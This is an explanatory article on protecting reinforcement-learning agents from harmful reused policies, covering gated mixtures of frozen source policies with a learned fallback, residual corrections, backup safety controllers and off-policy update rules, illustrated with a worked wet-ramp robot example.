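# Protecting an agent from bad reused policies with a learned fallback policy

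## How a reused policy can do harm, and what a fallback is for

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, an agent such as a robot or a game-playing program learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. This takes a lot of experience, so engineers often start an agent on a new task with policies (rules for choosing actions) from earlier tasks. Some of those old policies suit the new task badly. One protection against them is a *learned fallback*, an extra policy that starts untrained and learns on the new task. A network called the *gate* shifts weight towards the fallback in situations where the old policies do badly.

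### States, policies and advantages

OpenAI's *Part 1* explains the basic terms for beginners. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, and an *action* is a move open to the agent. A *policy* is the rule the agent uses to pick its actions. Many policies involve chance, so the usual notation is $\pi(a \mid s)$, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$. After each action, the environment, which is the world the agent acts in, gives the agent a number called the *reward*. The *return* is the sum of the rewards over a run, often discounted so that later rewards count for less. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Murphy (2024) defines the agent's goal as choosing the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards.

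Three further quantities measure how good a situation or a move is. The *value* $V^\pi(s)$ is the return the agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows policy $\pi$ from there on. The action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the same expectation when the agent first takes action $a$, whatever the policy would have picked, and follows $\pi$ afterwards. The *advantage* is the difference between them:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s).$$

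An action has a positive advantage when its expected return is higher than the policy's average in that state. Many learning algorithms work by making such actions more likely.

In an invented example, a robot on a wet ramp must choose once between going fast and going slow. If it goes fast, it falls and its return is −10, while going slow gets it to its destination with a return of +1. The robot has two policies from earlier jobs on dry ramps, where going fast did no damage. Source A goes fast with probability 0.9 and source B with probability 0.8. The robot also has an untrained fallback, which goes fast with probability 0.5. The value of source A on the wet ramp is 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × 1 = −8.9, and the other values are calculated the same way.

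| Policy | Probability of going fast | Value on the wet ramp | Advantage of going slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source A | 0.9 | −8.9 | +9.9 |
| Source B | 0.8 | −7.8 | +8.8 |
| Untrained fallback | 0.5 | −4.5 | +5.5 |
| Always slow | 0 | +1 | 0 |

The untrained fallback is also a poor policy. It beats the sources at the outset only because choosing at random is better than strongly favoring the wrong action. More importantly, the fallback's probability of 0.5 can change with experience, while the sources' probabilities of 0.9 and 0.8 are fixed.

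### Negative transfer

A *source policy* is a policy that someone trained or wrote for an earlier task and that stays fixed while the agent reuses it on a new task, called the *target task*. Zhang, Wu and Boulet (2023), in *Adaptive Aggregation for Safety-Critical Control*, assume that source and target tasks share the same states and actions and differ only in their dynamics, meaning how the world responds to an action. Dry and wet ramps fit this assumption because the robot and its two speeds are the same but the friction is different. In their setting, the agent receives only a source's mapping from states to actions, which may be a rule that a human wrote by hand. It doesn't know how well the source performed on its own task, so it has to discover a bad source by acting.

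Rajendran and colleagues' system A2T combines source policies with a learned fallback. Their paper, *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* (2017), describes *negative transfer* as transfer that hampers or slows learning when it should help. The natural comparison is the *from-scratch baseline*, which is the same learner on the same target task without any sources. Reuse does worse than this baseline if it ends at a worse policy, or if it reaches an equally good policy later, since the purpose of reuse is to save experience.

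In *Combining Trained Models in Reinforcement Learning*, Patil and Ghofrani (2026) reviewed the experimental literature, starting from 589 records and keeping 15 studies. Reuse tended to succeed when the source and target shared much of their structure, or when the method explicitly gated or aligned what it reused. Under a large mismatch, a source could hurt unless the method included such a step. The evidence is thin, because one person did all the screening and coding and the 15 studies used different tasks and baselines. Patil and Ghofrani also report a bias in how transfer studies measure savings, which is that they seldom count the training that produced the sources, so a reported saving may cover only the last stage of training.

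*Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* (2026) counts how often reuse did harm in offline Q-learning, where an agent estimates action values from a fixed store of recorded experience, without acting. It compares a policy learned from target records alone with one learned from the records of all sources together. At five sample sizes, with 30 runs each, pooling everything did material harm in 18, 20, 21, 17 and 8 runs, even though it gave the learner more data. A method that selected its sources did material harm in 3, 8, 8, 2 and 0 runs. At the fifth sample size, it still did slightly worse than the target-only policy in about one run in six, but by too little to count as material harm. These experiments show that indiscriminate reuse can do worse than no reuse in more than half of the runs, but they reused data rather than finished policies, so they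 are weak evidence of how often a gate would fail.

The same experiments also showed that a lower average error in the value estimates did not guarantee a better policy, because a policy depends on which action has the highest estimated value in each state. An agent could have excellent estimates for a thousand other states and still lose 11 points on the ramp by ranking fast above slow there.

A single comparison can also make transfer look worse than it is. In one comparison in *Enhancing Deep Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Motion Planning via Task Decomposition* (2026), transfer averaged 0.57, against 0.67 for training from scratch with the same family of algorithm. The spreads were 0.25 and 0.22, and results differed widely between random seeds, so the gap may be luck. The choice of source had a more consistent effect. When the task was to slide an object past an obstacle, robots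 first trained to pick things up did better than robots trained only to reach, probably because picking up, like sliding, involves contact with an object.

### Bad everywhere, or bad in some states

Negative transfer has two forms, which call for different remedies. A source policy may be bad in every state of the target task, as a policy trained with the sign of the reward reversed would be. The agent should give such a source no weight in any state. Probably more often, a source is bad only in some states. The dry-ramp policies may be perfectly good on the flat floor before the ramp, and a robot that discarded them because of the ramp would have to relearn how to cross the floor. In this case the agent needs to judge the source separately in each state, which is why the gate takes the state as its input.

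Rajendran and colleagues illustrate the second form with a tennis learner who has two coaches, one with a good forehand and a weak backhand, the other with the reverse. The learner does best to copy the first coach on the forehand side and the second on the backhand side. The paper calls this choice by situation selective transfer. But both coaches are bad at drop shots, so the learner has to work that stroke out alone.

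The drop shot is the reason for having a fallback at all. Suppose the robot on the ramp divides its decision between the two sources, giving weight $w$ to source A and $1-w$ to source B. Its probability of going fast is then

$$0.9\,w + 0.8\,(1-w),$$

which lies between 0.8 and 0.9 for every $w$ from 0 to 1. The best the robot can do is to follow source B alone, for a value of −7.8. A perfect gate over these two sources would still send the robot down the ramp eight times in ten. Only a policy outside the set, one that can learn to go slow, opens the way to +1.

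### Lower return and safety violations

So far, harm has meant a lower return. A fall may also harm the robot or a person nearby in a way that no later reward can undo. This harm can be missed if we look only at return, because return is a sum and other rewards can offset the penalty for a fall. For example, a robot that makes ten slow trips and falls once has a return of 0, the same as a robot that never left its charger.

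Zhang and colleagues therefore keep two accounts. They mark certain states as unsafe in advance and attach a separate cost to actions that break a constraint. The agent then looks for the policy with the highest return among those whose expected cost stays under a limit:

$$\max_\pi \; V^\pi(d_0) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \overline{V}^\pi(d_0) \le \delta .$$

Here $d_0$ is the distribution of starting states, $V^\pi$ is the ordinary value, $\overline{V}^\pi$ is the expected discounted cost, and $\delta$ is the probability of failure the designer will tolerate. A *safety violation* means entering a state the designer has declared unacceptable, whatever the reward.

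An obvious alternative is to keep a single reward signal and penalise falls more heavily, say by −1,000 instead of −10. Some methods do add such penalties. Zhang and colleagues object to optimising the two goals jointly because exploring for reward and respecting constraints often conflict, and the compromise can leave the agent with a worse result. Even with a well-chosen penalty, the robot still has to fall during training to learn from it. Zhang and colleagues want the robot to be safe while it collects experience, as well as when it follows the final policy.

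The two kinds of harm, lower return and safety violations, need different fallbacks. The learned fallback addresses lower return by giving the agent a policy that can improve where the sources do badly. The *backup policy* addresses safety violations. It is a separate policy, usually fixed, that takes over when an action looks too dangerous. Neither can replace the other. The untrained fallback falls on the ramp half the time, and it learns to stop falling partly from those falls. A backup policy that parks the robot at the first sign of water prevents every fall, but the robot then learns nothing about crossing the ramp.

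The learned fallback goes back to 2015 drafts of the A2T paper, in which the system was first called ADAAPT. In those drafts, Rajendran and colleagues described its base network, which learns from scratch, as a fail-safe solution. Engineers call a device fail-safe if a breakdown leaves it in a harmless condition, as when a railway signal turns red in a power cut. The base network gives weaker protection, since it only ensures that the agent can still learn the task if every source turns out to be useless. Zhang and colleagues similarly object that A2T leaves out safety requirements and so could lead to serious failures. Their own system, AASC, has both a learned fallback and a backup policy.

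### The same words in opposite senses

The literature has no settled names for these parts, and the meanings of "base" and "fallback" vary between papers. In A2T, the "base network" is the newly learned policy that the agent can fall back on. *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (Malaniya, Bolychev and Osinenko, 2026) uses "base policy" for an already trained policy that might fail, in which case the system switches to the "fallback policy". This fallback is a fixed controller that does not learn and is proven to bring the system to a goal region and keep it there.

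| Work | Reused policy | Learned fallback | Backup policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A2T | source task solution | "base network" | none |
| Zhang and colleagues | "source policy" | "auxiliary network" | "backup policy" |
| Malaniya and colleagues | "base policy" | none | "fallback policy" |

The third row needs a qualification, because a backup policy in the wide sense can protect properties of the system other than safety. Malaniya and colleagues, for example, use their fixed controller to make sure the system reaches its goal, and they state that their method does not detect or prevent violations of constraints on states or actions.

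"Safety" is equally ambiguous. *Bayesian transfer for offline Q-learning with multi-task Gaussian processes* uses "safety gap" for the difference in quality between a policy that uses transfer and one learned from target data alone. A negative gap means negative transfer, not physical harm.

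## Combining source policies with a learned fallback

The robot on the ramp has three policies: source A, source B and the untrained fallback. In each state, A2T, the system in *Attend, Adapt and Transfer*, gives each policy a weight and acts on the weighted sum. Later designs keep this outline but differ in what they add up, how they set the weights, and whether the learned part is a complete policy or only a correction.

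### The A2T architecture

A2T requires source tasks with the same states and actions as the target task. With $N$ sources, each step runs as follows.

1. Each source takes the current state $s$ and returns its *solution* $K_i(s)$, which is either a list of action probabilities or a list of action values.
2. The learned fallback, a neural network that starts from random weights, returns its own solution $K_B(s)$ in the same form.
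3. The gate, a second neural network, takes the same state and returns $N+1$ scores $z_1(s), \dots, z_{N+1}(s)$, one for each source and a last one for the fallback.
4. A *softmax* function turns the scores into weights by exponentiating each score and dividing by the total:

$$w_i(s) = \frac{e^{z_i(s)}}{e^{z_1(s)} + \dots + e^{z_{N+1}(s)}}.$$

5. The weighted solutions add up to the combined policy's solution:

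$$K_T(s) = w_1(s)\,K_1(s) + \dots + w_N(s)\,K_N(s) + w_{N+1}(s)\,K_B(s).$$

6. The agent acts on $K_T(s)$. The reward that follows serves to adjust the gate and the fallback (by separate rules), while the sources stay as they were.

The softmax makes all the weights positive and makes them sum to 1. A sum with such weights is a *convex combination*, and a convex combination of probability distributions is also a probability distribution. With finite scores, a weight can come very close to 0 but never reach it, so A2T never disconnects a source completely.

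In most of the experiments on Atari games, the gate had the same layers as the fallback except for the output. Each network took four screen images as input and passed them through two layers of image filters and a hidden layer of 256 units. The agent therefore has to train two networks of similar size instead of the one that a learner without sources needs.

### The ramp with a gate

A gate that has learned nothing yet gives roughly equal weights. The robot then goes fast with probability

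$$\tfrac{1}{3}(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5) = 0.733,$$

for a value of −7.07. This is better than either source alone but worse than the untrained fallback, whose value was −4.5. On this ramp, the robot starts out worse off for having sources at all.

Suppose that after some training the fallback goes fast with probability 0.02, and the gate gives weights of 0.05 to each source and 0.90 to the fallback. The combined policy goes fast with probability

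$$0.05 \times 0.9 + 0.05 \times 0.8 + 0.90 \times 0.02 = 0.103.$$

The robot still falls on about one trip in ten (a probability of 0.103), five times as often as with the fallback alone. The source policies have only a tenth of the weight but account for 0.085 of that probability. The combined policy has a value of −0.13, compared with +0.78 for the fallback alone.

The gate produces these weights when it scores the fallback about 2.9 points above each source, since $\ln(0.90/0.05) \approx 2.9$. A lead of 6.9 points would reduce each source's weight to about 0.001 and the probability of going fast to 0.022. Protecting the agent therefore requires both a good fallback and a gate that scores it far above the sources.

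### Probabilities or action values

Mixing the policies' action probabilities is equivalent to drawing one policy at random, with the gate's weights as the probabilities, and letting that policy choose the action. The agent falls in the example because, one time in ten, it draws a source policy, which nearly always goes fast.

A2T can also mix action values. The agent then takes the action with the highest combined value, apart from occasional random moves for exploration, so a bad source does no harm as long as the best action still ranks first. Suppose source A learned on its dry ramp that going fast is worth +5 and going slow +1, while the trained fallback has the correct values for the wet ramp, −10 and +1. With half the weight on each, going fast has a combined value of −2.5 and going slow +1, so the robot goes slow except when it explores.

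But values depend on the units of reward. If source A's engineers had used a reward scale ten times larger, its values would be +50 and +10, and the same equal weights would give 20 for fast and 5.5 for slow, so the robot would go fast. To prevent this, the gate would have to give the source a weight below 0.22, whereas any weight below 0.73 was enough before. Rajendran and colleagues used a network trained on the game Freeway as a misleading source for another game, Pong. *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* notes that the two games have the same range of optimal values and the same actions, so differences of scale did not affect the test.

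The choice between mixing probabilities and mixing values often depends on the learning algorithm. Rajendran and colleagues mixed probabilities when they used algorithms that adjust a policy directly, and values when they used Q-learning. Mixing values also requires sources with value estimates, which a hand-written rule lacks.

### Why the sources stay frozen

An engineer could let the source policies learn on the target task too. Rajendran and colleagues advise against it because, in their experience, updating the sources made them forget much of what they had learned and weakened the transfer. Zhang and colleagues give the same reason in almost the same words. Both papers report this only as a passing observation, so it is weak evidence for a general rule.

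A stronger, practical reason to keep the sources fixed is that the agent then needs only their outputs. A source can be a program whose internals nobody can inspect, or a policy that another company runs on its own computers. But nobody can repair a source with a small flaw, so the fallback has to learn the corrected behaviour itself.

A2T's requirement that all tasks have identical states and actions is more restrictive. In *Generalized Adaptive Transfer Network*, Verma, Nallarasan and Ravindran (2025) try to remove it while keeping A2T's fallback and softmax gate. They train a network that compresses states from all tasks into a shared code, which the gate takes as input. Another network picks a few sources for each episode (two in their experiments), so the agent doesn't have to run the whole library. During training, they also add noise to the states and penalise large changes in the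 output to make the policy less sensitive to changes in the environment.

Verma and colleagues report higher scores than A2T in three domains, with five runs each, and a quarter less training time. Their formula includes a function that translates a state of the target task for each source, but none that translates actions, so it's unclear how the agent should add the outputs of two policies that choose from different sets of actions.

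### Averaging continuous actions

Many robots don't choose from a list of actions. Their policies return numbers, such as a torque for each joint. Barekatain, Yonetani and Hamaya (2019), in *MULTIPOLAR*, designed a combination for this case. They imagine a new factory robot that receives policies from older robots with different limb lengths, masses and friction. Each source supplies one definite action per state and no probabilities, so the agent can't use A2T's lottery. MULTIPOLAR adds up the actions themselves. With $N$ sources, the result is

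$$F(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \theta_i \odot a_i(s) \;+\; F_{\text{aux}}(s).$$

Here $a_i(s)$ is the action of source $i$, a list with one number per joint. The learned list $\theta_i$ has one scaling weight per joint, and $\odot$ multiplies the two lists entry by entry. The last term, $F_{\text{aux}}(s)$, is the learned fallback, a network that adds a *residual*, or correction, to the scaled average of the sources. All scaling weights start at 1, so the robot begins with the plain average of its sources plus the untrained network's output. For exploration, the robot draws its actual action from a bell curve centred on $F(s)$.

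MULTIPOLAR's scaling weights don't have to sum to 1, so it can produce actions that no convex combination of the same sources can. Suppose two sources call for torques of 0.4 and 0.6, but the new robot is heavier and needs 1.0. Any weighted average of the two lies between 0.4 and 0.6, but scaling both by 2 before averaging them gives 1.0. A negative weight could reverse a source whose motor turns the other way.

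The scaling weights don't depend on the state. Barekatain and colleagues argue that a difference in dynamics changes the best action in every state, so the same weights should work in all of them. Sharing the weights also leaves fewer parameters to learn. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot with three action values, combining four sources takes only 12 weights, while A2T needs a second network.

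The argument holds for a robot that is heavier wherever it goes, but not for the wet ramp, where only one stretch of ground is different. The same weights then have to work on both the dry floor and the ramp, so the residual, which unlike the weights depends on the state, has to cancel the sources' excess speed on the ramp. An experiment on Hopper suggests that this dependence on the state matters. The average reward was 283 for the full system, 237 with all scaling weights fixed at 1, and 187 with a residual that was the same in every state.

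Zhang and colleagues make the same criticism of the fixed weights, and their system, AASC, replaces them with a gate. In each state, the gate assigns a separate weight to every entry of each source's action and of the fallback's action. The agent adds up the weighted actions, and a separate safeguard can then override the result.

The AASC paper contradicts itself about these weights. Its main text calls them "neither normalized nor regularized", a phrase that also appears in the MULTIPOLAR paper, but its appendix describes a gate with a softmax output. If the softmax output is the final weight, AASC computes a weighted average and can't double a torque as MULTIPOLAR can, unless the fallback learns to supply the difference. If the weights are unconstrained, AASC is MULTIPOLAR with weights that vary by state. Anyone rebuilding the system has to pick one reading. Under the softmax reading,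 AASC differs from MULTIPOLAR both in normalizing the weights and in varying them by state, so a better score for AASC could come from either change.

| | A2T | MULTIPOLAR | AASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent adds up | action probabilities or action values | actions | actions |
| Do the weights depend on the state? | yes | no | yes |
| Do the weights sum to 1? | yes | no | no in the main text, yes if the softmax in the appendix is final |
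| Learned fallback | complete policy with its own weight | correction added to the sources' average | network with its own weight, which the paper also describes as a correction |

### Steering into the obstacle

Averaging actions can be dangerous even when every source is good. Suppose the robot approaches a pillar. One source steers 30 degrees left and the other 30 degrees right, and either action would avoid it. With equal weights, their average is straight ahead, into the pillar.

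*Manipulate by Seeing* (2023) describes this failure in an experiment where a robot had to push a block to a target without disturbing an obstacle in the middle. The researchers recorded 100 demonstrations, half going left and half going right, and trained a policy to predict the demonstrated action with the smallest average squared error. The policy learned to push the block forward into the obstacle. A controller that compared possible next states and picked one got the block around the obstacle. The failed policy imitated recorded actions and had no gate, but it averaged conflicting actions in the same way.

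Unequal weights help only if the difference between them is large enough. If the source that steers left has weight $w$ and the other has $1-w$, the robot steers $30 - 60w$ degrees to the right. If the pillar blocks 10 degrees on either side of straight ahead, the robot hits it for every $w$ between one third and two thirds. A gate that gradually shifts weight from one source to the other as the robot advances has to pass through this range. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) proves a related result for policies that turn a random input into an action. If the action changes smoothly with the input, the policy can't produce actions from two separate safe options without also producing some of the forbidden actions between them.

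A learned residual can fix the problem, since a correction of more than 10 degrees to either side is enough to miss the pillar. But the robot has to learn this correction first, and MULTIPOLAR's exploration makes early training worse because the bell curve peaks straight ahead.

Mixing the sources' action probabilities avoids averaging their actions. Suppose a robot can go left, straight or right, and one source always goes left while the other always goes right. If the sources are weighted equally, A2T's combination of them gives left and right a probability of 0.5 each and straight a probability of 0. MULTIPOLAR's version for discrete actions instead combines the sources' choices as scores and applies a softmax. With scaling weights of 1 and no residual, the scores are 0.5, 0 and 0.5, so the robot goes straight with probability 0.23. Scaling weights of 5 would reduce this to 0.04.

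Even with A2T's random draw, the robot can hit the pillar. It draws again at every step, so it may go left, then right, then left, and drift forward into the pillar. A robot that follows one policy for a while avoids this. *FAST* (2025) describes such a design. As in A2T, the sources are frozen and a new policy learns on the target task, but only one policy acts at a time. At intervals, the agent uses a measure of similarity between tasks to choose either a source or the new policy. The best interval depends on the task. If it is long, a robot that picked a dry-floor policy on the floor could be halfway down the wet ramp before the next comparison.

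### Corrections to frozen robot policies

Recent robotics research has taken up the residual more than the gate over many sources. The source is now usually a single large policy, often a *vision-language-action model*, which is a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Retraining such a model is expensive, so researchers freeze it and train a small network beside it. *Self-Correcting VLA* (2026) uses a typical form,

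$$a = a_{\text{base}} + \lambda\, a_{\text{res}},$$

where $a_{\text{base}}$ is the frozen policy's action, $a_{\text{res}}$ is the learned correction and $\lambda$ sets how much the correction counts. *Residual Off-Policy RL for Finetuning Behavior Cloning Policies* (2025) gives two reasons for this arrangement. It works however the frozen policy was built, and limiting the size of the correction keeps early exploration close to behaviour that already has some success.

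*FAR-Dex* (2026) argues that a single $\lambda$ for the whole robot can be too crude when the robot has many joints. It gives each part of the action its own weight, which changes with the phase of the task. AASC similarly replaces one fixed set of weights with weights that depend on the state.

The correction also needs a training schedule and a training environment. *ResMerge* (2026), which adds corrections for a sequence of tasks, first lets the frozen policy act alone and then applies the correction at random steps, increasingly often. *VLaRL* (2026) trains the correction entirely in simulation and then moves it to the real robot.

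*Dejavu* (2025) argues that learning a correction to a frozen policy is better than learning a complete new policy, because a new policy has to relearn the whole task, while learning a correction only requires searching near actions that already work. When the correction is uncertain, it shrinks towards zero and the robot does what the frozen policy would have done. In the paper's experiments, a version that predicted complete actions did worse.

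This argument depends on the frozen policy being good. Here the robot falls back to the old policy, whereas an A2T agent falls back from old policies to a new one. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) state explicitly in *Find Something You Can't Do* that their frozen model must already have some competence at every task. Their correction starts at zero and has a fixed maximum size. The robot uses a learned estimate of action values to choose between applying the correction and keeping the frozen model's action. Over eight real tasks, the success rate rose from 55% to 71.9%.

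On the wet ramp, the same design could fail. Suppose the frozen policy drives at 3 metres per second, the safe speed is 0.5, and the correction can change the speed by at most 1. The robot can't go slower than 2 metres per second, however long it trains. A larger limit would solve this but also widen the search that the limit is meant to keep narrow. A fallback that is a complete policy has no such limit, though it has more to learn.

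*When, Where, and What to Correct* (Singh, Caniot and colleagues, 2026) adds a gate that is either open or closed. The robot executes exactly the frozen policy's action when the gate is closed, and adds the correction when it is open. A person watched 8 to 10 training runs per task and nudged the arm when it was about to go wrong, and the gate learned to recognise the five moments before each nudge. It opened in all ten later runs without a person. A gate trained on the moments during the nudges never opened in such runs, probably because the person had already changed the situation by then.

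The correction was learned by trial and error with a reward. Over three tasks that needed precision, such as putting a marker into a narrow groove, it raised average success from 33.3% to 75.0%, with 12 trials per task and method. Singh and colleagues also trained a network to copy the human nudges directly, using the same gate. On tray stacking, this reduced successes from 7 to 3 out of 12, while the reward-trained correction succeeded all 12 times. The comparison is imperfect because the copying network could move all seven joints freely, while the reward-trained correction could move them only in combinations the human had used.

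On the marker task, the gate detected only 17 of 36 nudges in runs held out from its training. When such a gate stays closed by mistake, the robot repeats the frozen policy's error.

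## Training the fallback on actions chosen by other policies

A robot's learned part has to train on experience that it only partly produced, whether the robot corrects one frozen policy or mixes several complete ones. On the wet ramp, the robot with an untrained gate goes fast with probability 0.733, while its fallback alone would go fast with probability 0.5. The robot's records therefore contain more fast trips than the fallback would have made, and the fallback has to learn from them how to improve its own choices.

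Murphy calls the policy that chose the recorded actions the *behaviour policy*. Learning is *on-policy* when the agent improves the behaviour policy itself, and *off-policy* when it improves a different one. In A2T, the behaviour policy is the combined policy, $\pi_T$. The gate learns on-policy because its weights are part of $\pi_T$. The fallback, $\pi_B$, learns off-policy whenever the sources have much of the weight.

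The difference matters for REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm that adjusts a policy directly. After each episode, it makes the actions taken more likely, in proportion to the return. These adjustments should average to the *gradient*, the direction in which the policy's expected return rises fastest. In *Sample Complexity of Variance-Reduced Policy Gradient*, Paczolay, Papini and colleagues (2026) point out that they do so only if the policy being improved also produced the episodes.

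### The as-if update

A2T updates the fallback as if it had chosen every action itself. For REINFORCE, *Attend, Adapt and Transfer* gives one rule for the gate's parameters $\theta_a$ and another for the fallback's parameters $\theta_b$:

$$\theta_a \leftarrow \theta_a + \alpha_a\,(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{M} \frac{\partial \log \pi_T(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \theta_a}, \qquad
\theta_b \leftarrow \theta_b + \alpha_b\,(r-b)\sum_{t=1}^{M} \frac{\partial \log \pi_B(a_t \mid s_t)}{\partial \theta_b}.$$

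Here $r$ is the return of an episode with $M$ steps, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ set the step sizes. An episode's actions become more likely if its return is above the *baseline* $b$ and less likely if it is below. Both rules use the actions the agent drew from $\pi_T$, but the second rule uses the fallback's probabilities for those actions.

The more obvious choice would be to differentiate $\log \pi_T$ with respect to the fallback's parameters too. With $w_B$ for the fallback's weight in the current state, this gives

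$$\frac{\partial \log \pi_T(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta_b} = \frac{w_B\,\pi_B(a \mid s)}{\pi_T(a \mid s)}\;\frac{\partial \log \pi_B(a \mid s)}{\partial \theta_b}.$$

The fraction on the right is the probability that the fallback chose action $a$. If the fallback has a weight of 0.001 and the sources also favour the action, the fraction is around a thousandth or less, and the fallback hardly learns from that step. This can lead to a deadlock, in which the gate gives the fallback almost no weight because it performs poorly, and the low weight keeps it from improving. The as-if update replaces the fraction with 1, so the fallback learns from every step at the full rate, whatever its weight.

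A2T's actor-critic version works in the same way but updates after each step instead of each episode. A second network, the *critic*, learns an estimate $V$ of the value of each state. In place of $r-b$, the agent then uses the critic's error,

$$\delta_t = r_{t+1} + \gamma V(s_{t+1}) - V(s_t),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. This is positive when a step turned out better than the critic expected. A2T also divides the gradient of $\log \pi_B$ by its own magnitude, so only $\delta_t$ and the step size determine how far the fallback moves.

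MULTIPOLAR adds its learned correction to the sum of actions with a fixed coefficient of 1. The ordinary gradient of the combined policy therefore reaches the correction without being scaled down, so no as-if rule is needed.

### How the fallback copies a source

When a source does well in some part of the target task, the gate gives it weight there. Its actions bring high returns, so the as-if update makes them more likely under the fallback. The fallback gradually learns to copy the source in those states and, unlike the frozen source, can keep improving. While the fallback learns, the agent already benefits from the source through the combined policy.

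Rajendran and colleagues saw this in a simple corridor task. The agent started at either end and had to reach a point between them in as few steps as possible. One source always headed left and the other always headed right, so each was useful in one half of the corridor. By the end of training, the gate ignored the wrong source in each half but gave the fallback a high weight everywhere. They attribute this high weight to the fallback having learned to copy the combined policy.

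The paper also uses this copying to argue that off-policy learning does little damage here. Since $\pi_B$ moves towards $\pi_T$, it is always nearly on-policy, and it converged in the experiments, though this does not prove that it will converge in general. The argument also leaves open what the fallback converges to, because a fallback that moves towards a bad combined policy is nearly on-policy too.

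### A test with two actions

An invented example shows when the as-if update goes wrong. The agent chooses once between a bad action with reward 1 and a good action with reward 2. The fallback has a weight of 0.2 and picks each action with probability 0.5. A source has the remaining weight of 0.8 and always picks the bad action. The combined policy therefore picks the bad action with probability $0.8 + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 0.9$, and its mean return is 1.1.

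The fallback has two *logits*, one for each action, which are scores that a softmax turns into probabilities. If it picks the bad action with probability $p$, its own expected return is $p + 2(1-p) = 2 - p$. Raising the bad action's logit raises $p$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, so at $p = 0.5$ the correct gradient on that logit is $-0.25$, and following it makes the bad action less likely.

The as-if gradient averages over the combined policy's choices instead. At $p = 0.5$, raising the bad action's logit raises the log-probability of the bad action at a rate of 0.5 and lowers that of the good action at the same rate. The average is

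$$0.9\,(1-b)(0.5) - 0.1\,(2-b)(0.5) = 0.35 - 0.4\,b.$$

With a baseline of $b = 0$, the gradient is $+0.35$. Both rewards are positive, so each update makes the action taken more likely. The good action's reward is twice as large, but the agent takes the bad action nine times as often, so the fallback learns the bad action. With the mean return as the baseline, $b = 1.1$, the gradient is $-0.09$, which has the right sign but is only about a third of the right size. The gradient changes sign at $b = 0.875$.

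A poor baseline can reverse the direction of learning in off-policy learning, whereas in ordinary on-policy REINFORCE the baseline affects only the noise in the updates. If the fallback chose all the actions itself, both probabilities in the formula would be 0.5 and the result would be $-0.25$ for every $b$.

If the combined policy stayed the same and the baseline stayed at 0, the fallback would settle at $p \approx 0.82$, which is worse than its starting value of 0.5 but better than the combined policy's 0.9. In effect, the fallback imitates the combined policy, with each good action given double weight. With a baseline of 1.1, the gradient is $-0.09$ at every value of $p$, so the fallback would keep moving away from the bad action.

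The safety of the REINFORCE version of A2T therefore depends on its baseline, which the paper's formula does not specify. The actor-critic version has some protection because a trained critic estimates the value of states under the combined policy, which is 1.1 here. A critic that starts near 0 does not provide this protection early in training, when bad sources are likely to have the most weight.

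With more than two actions, the as-if gradient can favor the wrong action even when the baseline is the combined policy's mean reward. Suppose three actions give rewards of 0, 1 and 2, and the combined policy picks them with probabilities 0.8, 0.15 and 0.05, for a mean of 0.25. The as-if gradient on each logit is the action's probability under the combined policy times its reward above the mean, which gives $-0.2$, $+0.11$ and $+0.09$. The middle action gains more than the best one because the agent tries it three times as often. A fallback that had already dropped the worst action and preferred the best one would drift back towards the middle one.

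### Importance weights and their bound

*Importance sampling* corrects for the difference between two policies. The agent multiplies each sample by the ratio $\pi_B(a \mid s)/\pi_T(a \mid s)$, so that actions the combined policy overuses count for less. In the two-action example, the bad action gets a weight of $0.5/0.9 = 0.56$ and the good one a weight of $0.5/0.1 = 5$. With a baseline of 0, the gradient becomes

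$$0.9 \times 0.56 \times 1 \times 0.5 \;-\; 0.1 \times 5 \times 2 \times 0.5 = 0.25 - 0.5 = -0.25,$$

which is correct, and it stays correct for any other baseline.

Such ratios can become extremely large. In an example from Paczolay and colleagues, two policies draw a continuous action from bell curves with the same mean. The variance of the weights is infinite if the bell curve of the policy the agent wants to improve is at least $\sqrt{2}$ times as wide as the behaviour policy's.

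A mixture of probabilities that includes the fallback can't produce weights of this kind. The combined policy is a sum of terms that are never negative, and one of them is $w_B\,\pi_B$. Therefore

$$\pi_T(a \mid s) = w_B\,\pi_B(a \mid s) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\pi_i(a \mid s) \;\ge\; w_B\,\pi_B(a \mid s), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\pi_B(a \mid s)}{\pi_T(a \mid s)} \le \frac{1}{w_B}.$$

In the example, the bound is $1/0.2 = 5$, and the good action's weight reaches it because the source never picks that action. Statisticians call this approach *defensive importance sampling*, and *A weight-bounded importance sampling method for variance reduction* (2018) derives the same bound for any mixture that includes the distribution of interest with a known share. For a share of $\alpha$, Paczolay and colleagues also bound the variance of the weights by $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, which is 4 in the example.

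The table compares the possible updates in the two-action example. The multipliers show how much each kind of step counts towards the fallback's update.

| Update | Multiplier, bad action | Multiplier, good action | Gradient with baseline 0 | Gradient with baseline 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient of the combined policy | 0.11 | 1 | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| As-if update | 1 | 1 | +0.35 | −0.09 |
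| Importance weights | 0.56 | 5 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Importance weights capped at 2 | 0.56 | 2 | +0.05 | −0.12 |

Capping the weights is a common way to reduce noise, but the last row shows that a cap can bring back the wrong sign.

The bound of $1/w_B$ is least useful in states where the fallback has the least weight. At $w_B = 0.001$, a single step can be weighted by as much as 1,000. The updates are still correct on average, but the fallback barely changes on most steps and changes sharply on a few rare ones. The as-if update gives steadier learning in these states, but it is biased.

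The weights can get much larger in longer tasks, because the agent has to multiply the ratios of all the steps in an episode to get the gradient of the fallback's own return with REINFORCE. With $w_B = 0.2$, the bound on this product for ten steps is $5^{10}$, or nearly 10 million.

Paczolay and colleagues avoid this growth by picking one of two policies at random at the start of each episode and using it until the end. If they pick the policy of interest with probability $\alpha$, the weight of an episode is at most $1/\alpha$, however long the episode lasts. The two policies are the current and previous versions of the same policy, and based on their analysis, they favour an even split.

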